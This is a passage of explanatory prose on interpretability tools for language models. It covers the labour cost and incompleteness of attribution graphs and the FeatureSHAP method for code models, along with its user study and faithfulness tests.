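For language models that write text, researchers also draw attribution graphs, which show which internal features affected an output and how those features affected each other. An ordinary saliency map doesn't show these intermediate steps. People have to work out what each feature in the graph means. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) calls this step "human-labor-intensive", and *ADAG* (2026) describes it as an ad hoc process that takes extensive analysis by researchers. Both propose having a language model write the descriptions.

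Marks and colleagues drew graphs of how a model chooses between "has" and "have" in phrases such as "the girls that the teacher sees". They chose small graphs to keep the number of nodes manageable, but these still had 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma. At an assumed two minutes per node, reading them would take about 3 hours for Pythia and 7 for Gemma.

The small graphs were also far from complete. When the researchers replaced everything outside the graph with average values, the graph recovered only 21% of the model's performance on the task. Some nodes represented the part of the activations that the dictionary failed to capture, and nobody could interpret those nodes directly. An engineer who spent a day on the Gemma graph would therefore understand part of one grammatical rule and could still miss a shortcut in the part she left out.

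FeatureSHAP, a tool for language models that write or summarise computer code, reduces the amount to read by producing one map for the whole answer instead of one per token. Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*. The tool first divides the prompt into meaningful parts, such as one requirement or one statement. A prompt of 200 tokens might become 8 parts, which reduces the number of possible combinations from 2²⁰⁰ to 2⁸ = 256. The tool then removes combinations of parts, runs the model again, measures how similar the new output is to the original, and computes a Shapley value for each part. The map doesn't show which part of the prompt led to which line of code.

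The researchers asked 37 people to rate six of these maps on a scale from 1 to 5. The median rating was 4 for whether the maps highlighted the parts most important to the model, and also 4 for whether they were useful. Some people said the maps helped them check whether the model had considered every requirement. One planned to rewrite a prompt after seeing how little weight the model gave a requirement. Another worried about relying on the highlights: "I might mistakenly accept generated code that does the highlighting things well".

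Most participants were students, and only 18.9% worked in industry. Their importance ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness. The survey had no group without maps and did not test whether the maps improved people's decisions.

Vitale and colleagues tested faithfulness separately by inserting an irrelevant sentence, such as one about zebras in caves, into each prompt. FeatureSHAP gave these sentences average scores between 0.01 and 0.05, compared with 0.16 to 0.19 for random scores. But they kept only the prompts where the added sentence left the model's output exactly the same. For GPT-4.1-nano, 127 of 1,140 coding tasks passed this filter and a limit on the number of parts. Someone looking for shortcuts would be most interested in the prompts excluded because the irrelevant sentence changed the code.
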